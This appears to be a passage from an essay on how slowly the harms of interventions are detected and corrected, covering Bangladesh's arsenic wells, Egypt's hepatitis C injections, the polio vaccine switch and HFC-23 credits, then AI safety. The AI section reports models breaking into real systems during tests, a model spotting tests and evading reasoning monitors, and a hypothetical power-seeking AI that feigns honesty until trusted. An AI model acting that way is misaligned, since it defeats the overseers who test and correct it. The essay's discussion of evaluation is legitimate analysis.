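Feedback can fail at any of these four points. If each has an independent 80% chance of going well, all four go well about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

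### Arsenic in Bangladesh's wells

In the 1970s, many Bangladeshi children died of diarrhoea after drinking from dirty ponds. UNICEF and the government installed tubewells, narrow pipes with hand pumps that draw groundwater, and private firms later added millions more. Nobody tested the water for arsenic, which occurs naturally in the ground there, because the standard tests did not include it. *When Water Quality Crises Drive Change* cites an estimate that 2.5 million tubewells were serving 95% of the rural population by the early 1990s.

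Arsenic has no taste or smell, and it harms people slowly. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman) reports that skin lesions typically appear after about ten years and cancers after more than 20. In 1983 a dermatologist in Calcutta identified the first patients, who were from the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal, and by 1987 had seen several from Bangladesh. Tests confirmed arsenic in Bangladeshi wells in 1993. Yet by 1997 UNICEF was reporting that it had beaten its target of giving 80% of the population access to water it described as safe.

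In 2000 Smith and colleagues estimated that 35 to 77 million people were at risk. They warned that water with ten times the national limit of arsenic may eventually cause fatal cancer in one in ten people who drink it. The cause and the remedy were clear by then, and many villages had a safe well nearby. But in three years the emergency programme had reached only a few hundred villages. Human Rights Watch (2016) estimated that 20 million people were still drinking water above the limit, and cited a study that put deaths at 43,000 a year. The Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics' *Water Quality Thematic Report* (2021) shows that a 2019 survey still found 17.5 million people drinking water above the limit, 26 years after tests confirmed the problem.

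Much of the harm was reversible. Columbia Climate School's *Reducing Arsenic in Drinking Water Cuts Risk of Death* (2025) describes a study that followed nearly 11,000 Bangladeshi adults for 20 years. People whose arsenic levels fell from high to low had the same death rate as people whose levels had always been low. Those who switched wells may also have looked after their health in other ways, but the researchers adjusted for age, smoking and social status, and larger falls in arsenic went with larger falls in deaths. A faster response would therefore have saved lives even among people who had already drunk the water for years.

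Whether the wells did net harm depends on how many children they saved. According to *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh*, infant deaths from diarrhoea fell from as many as 36 per 1,000 births in the 1970s to 13. With about 3 million births a year, that is 69,000 fewer deaths annually. The wells would have to account for about 60% of the fall to match 43,000 arsenic deaths. The share would be lower if measured in years of life, because infants who die lose more of them. But according to the same study, the wells probably don't deserve most of the credit, and oral rehydration salts, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea, are another explanation. The study also links efforts to avoid arsenic to more diarrhoea, so the correction had a side effect.

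### Egypt's injections against schistosomiasis

From the 1950s to the 1980s, Egypt's health ministry treated schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, with injections of tartar emetic. Elgharably, Gomaa and colleagues (2016) note in *Hepatitis C in Egypt* that the ministry was following WHO's advice. Health workers gave more than 2 million injections a year between 1964 and 1982, according to *Prevalence and Modes of Transmission of Hepatitis C Virus Infection*. They reused needles and syringes, often after boiling them for less than two minutes, which spread hepatitis C, a virus that can destroy the liver over several decades.

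Nobody could have tested for the virus at the time, because scientists did not identify it until 1989. But doctors had known since the 1940s that dirty needles could spread hepatitis, so the danger was foreseeable. Officials did not recognize what had happened until 2000, more than 40 years after the injections began. By then over 60% of people born in the 1940s in some Nile Delta villages had been infected, compared with about 9% of those born after 1980.

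The number of infections the campaign caused is much harder to estimate. *Hepatitis C virus infection and risk factors among patients and health-care workers* reports that 3 to 5 million people received the injections and that 6 million Egyptians were chronically infected. But *Female Genital Cutting and Hepatitis C Spread in Egypt* points out that in many studies fewer than 20% of those who tested positive had ever had the injections, and that similar campaigns elsewhere did not lead to such an epidemic. If that share holds for the whole country, the needles directly infected at most about 1.2 million of the 6 million. *A cross-sectional household cluster serosurvey of hepatitis C virus antibodies* adds that the campaign can't explain infections among people born since the 1980s. The campaign can't have infected them directly, but people it did infect could have passed the virus on for decades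 through other unsafe medical care.

The campaign ended because a better, oral drug became available, not because anyone had noticed the harm. Drugs that cure most cases of hepatitis C arrived in the 2010s. In 2018 and 2019 Egypt tested almost 50 million people and offered treatment to those infected, and in 2023 WHO recognised that the country was on course to eliminate the disease. This was an impressive correction, but some infected people had already died of liver disease.

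### The 2016 polio vaccine switch

Oral polio vaccine contains weakened live virus. Where few children are vaccinated, this virus can spread, regain the ability to paralyse and cause outbreaks. The vaccine used to cover three types of polio, although wild type 2 was last found in 1999. According to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015), type 2 vaccine virus had caused more than 97% of the 686 paralysis cases in such outbreaks since 2006. So in April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to a version without type 2.

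Early reviews called the 2016 polio vaccine switch a success. According to *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* (Alleman, Jorba and colleagues, 2020), forecasts had suggested that outbreaks would fall towards zero within four years. Instead, annual cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth. Molodecky and Sutter (2024) call the switch a failure in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, which reports more than 3,300 paralysed children and $1.8 billion spent on responding to outbreaks.

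In the six years and four months before the switch, there were 318 such cases. At that rate, there would have been about 400 in the following eight years, but there were roughly 2,900 more than that. However, the old vaccine directly paralysed 200 to 400 people a year. If type 2 caused half of those cases, dropping it prevented 800 to 1,600 over eight years. That is fewer than the 2,900 extra cases, so on these figures the switch did net harm.

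Detection worked fairly well. Laboratories can tell from a virus's genes that it came from a vaccine and roughly how long it has been spreading, although samples often arrived late. The worst failures were in the response. Molodecky and Sutter blame vaccination campaigns that were too small, too late and badly run, and leaders who did not recognise how serious the problem had become. The partnership that runs polio eradication commissioned their evaluation in August 2023, more than seven years after the switch.

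Going back was also difficult because the main vaccine against type 2 outbreaks contained live type 2 virus and could start new outbreaks. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 22 of the 26 new strains found after the switch came from vaccine used within the country. The situation is now improving. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports 183 cases in Africa this year and five outbreaks closed.

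### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. From 2005, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying this gas under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations carbon market that counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Companies in rich countries bought the credits instead of cutting their own emissions. Destroying HFC-23 is cheap, and Michael Wara warned in *Nature* in 2007 that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

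Suppose a factory that would normally release 150 tonnes of HFC-23 a year deliberately produces 300 tonnes, destroys it all and sells credits for the equivalent of 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It has prevented only 1.75 million tonnes of emissions, but the credits let buyers emit an extra 3.5 million, so total emissions rise by 1.75 million tonnes. Even a valid credit only offsets the tonne its buyer emits, so each excess credit adds a tonne to the total.

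In 2010 the campaign group CDM Watch used the factories' own monitoring reports to argue that this was happening. Some plants had produced less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it. The market's board tightened the rules in 2011, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in May 2013, eight years after the first projects. By 2012 nearly half of the credits the market had issued came from these projects, though nobody knows how many were excess. In Russia, which had a separate scheme, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that plants increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the increase. They published this in 2015, after the scheme's first trading period had ended.

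Banning the credits removed the reason to make extra HFC-23, but it also ended the payment for destroying it. China and India later reported that they had almost eliminated their emissions, but Kieran Stanley and colleagues estimated from atmospheric measurements that the world released 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the most ever recorded. That is equivalent to about 186 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the gas stays in the air for more than two centuries.

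### Are these cases typical?

Harm from health programmes can take a long time to show up, as it did with arsenic and hepatitis C. The polio outbreaks and the excess credits appeared within a few years, but people then took years to respond.

These are some of the worst known cases, however, and people have corrected other harmful interventions quickly. In August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea. By the following July, doctors had reported 15 infants with a dangerous bowel blockage after vaccination. Officials suspended its use that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

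We cannot use a list of known harms to work out how often correction succeeds, because the list leaves out harms that nobody has noticed. The known cases do show that health and climate programmes can do serious damage for decades while meeting their official targets.

### What trials can't see

A trial measures only the outcomes its designers choose, in the people and over the period they choose. For example, a two-year trial of tubewells that counted only cases of diarrhoea would have missed the arsenic.

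Trials also miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 participants suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (a standard approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of participants). At that rate, a programme that reaches 100 million people would cause about 100,000 cases. Trials can also miss harm that spreads to the comparison group, as antibiotic resistance may.

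Better study design can fix some of this. The Kenyan cash study found effects on neighbours because the researchers set out to look for them. A trial of malaria nets could also record how much chicken each household eats. But it would not show whether the chickens' lives are worth living, and no trial could run long enough to measure effects on the saved children's great-grandchildren.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't avoid this problem by asking only what works in practice. On this view, people can trust their intuitive comparisons when they understand how a strategy works and have seen similar strategies succeed consistently, but only for effects on the scale where they have that experience. By this standard, people can trust their judgment about how bed nets affect child deaths in the next few years, but not about the nets' total effect on everyone, including animals and future generations.

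### What AI safety workers can find out

For years, people working on AI safety got little feedback. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that this had completely changed and there were now many projects with clear goals and deliverables. For instance, researchers can train a model to deceive people and then check whether their methods expose it. They can also compare a copy of a model trained with a safety method to one trained without it. Such experiments take weeks or months and have a proper comparison group.

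Feedback from outside the laboratory has improved too:

- Companies publish investigations of their own failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated.
- Outside evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six people from the nonprofit METR have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November.
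- Some governments require companies to report serious incidents. California has allowed them 15 days since January 2026. New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

All this makes people more likely to discover a dangerous model or a safety method that doesn't work. It helps much less in detecting the other harms that critics fear from AI safety work. For example, an incident report can show that a model ignored its instructions, but not whether safety research brought that model to market a year early.

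Even the feedback on models may become less reliable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Karnofsky described an extreme case in which a power-seeking AI system might do best by being helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything, and only then acting against them. The wells in Bangladesh also passed every test that people thought to run, but testing for arsenic doesn't change how it behaves, as testing a model might.

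### Effects with no comparison group

There is only one world in which to observe the AI race, so nobody can compare it with a similar world that had no safety researchers. Waiting to see what happens would not help much either. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 1% a year without safety work, and that the work either halves this or doubles it. The chance of getting through 20 years safely is then 90% if the work helps and 67% if it does harm. Someone who began with even odds and then saw 20 safe years should raise the probability that the work helps to only

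0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.67) = 57%

By contrast, a few hundred test runs are enough to detect a fall in covert actions as large as the one Apollo Research and OpenAI measured. Accidents short of a catastrophe are also more frequent, so they provide more evidence, but only if they have the same causes as the catastrophe people want to prevent.

The critic's premise about AI safety is therefore wrong about many technical methods but largely right about the field's effect on extinction risk. It is partly right about the field's effects on politics and competition. These may become visible within a few years, but people will disagree about what caused them.

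The table applies the four questions to the main interventions and the harm that each might do.

| Intervention and possible harm | How soon does it appear? | Can anyone trace it? | Has anyone acted? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubewells: arsenic | After 10 to 20 years or more | Yes, by testing wells | Slowly | Largely, for survivors |
| Egypt's injections: hepatitis C | After decades | Partly | Decades later | Mostly, for survivors |
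| Polio switch: outbreaks | Within 3 years | Yes, from the virus's genes | Too slowly | Not the paralysis |
| HFC-23 credits: extra emissions | Within a few years | Yes, from factory records | After 6 to 8 years | No |
| Azithromycin: resistance | Within months | In healthy carriers, not yet in deaths | Yes, WHO limited its use | Sometimes it fades |
| Cleaner ship fuel: warming | Within years | Partly, by satellite | Regulators accepted it | Only by polluting again |
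| Palm oil diesel: cleared land | Within years | Only with models | The EU is phasing it out | Not for decades |
| Cash grants: dearer food | Within months | Yes, with the right trial | Some charities pay whole villages | Prices yes, stunting mostly no |
| Cage-free barns: pecking | Within one flock | Yes, by counting deaths | Yes, farmers adapted | For later flocks |
| Malaria nets: more farmed animals | After decades | Barely | No | No |
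| AI safety methods: hidden misbehaviour | Within months, unless the model conceals it | Usually, by experiment | Sometimes | Usually, before release |
| AI safety field: faster race or political backlash | Within years | Not reliably | People disagree about the need | Rarely |
| AI safety field: higher extinction risk | Perhaps only in a catastrophe | No | No | No |

For the next polio vaccine withdrawal, Molodecky and Sutter recommend defining success and failure in advance, reviewing progress every three months and asking critics to prepare an alternative plan. They also suggest considering withdrawal region by region, which would give officials a comparison group that the 2016 switch lacked. AI safety organisations could copy much of this. A training programme with more good applicants than places, for example, could choose among them at random and check five years later whether the people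 it accepted were more likely than the others to be building more powerful AI.
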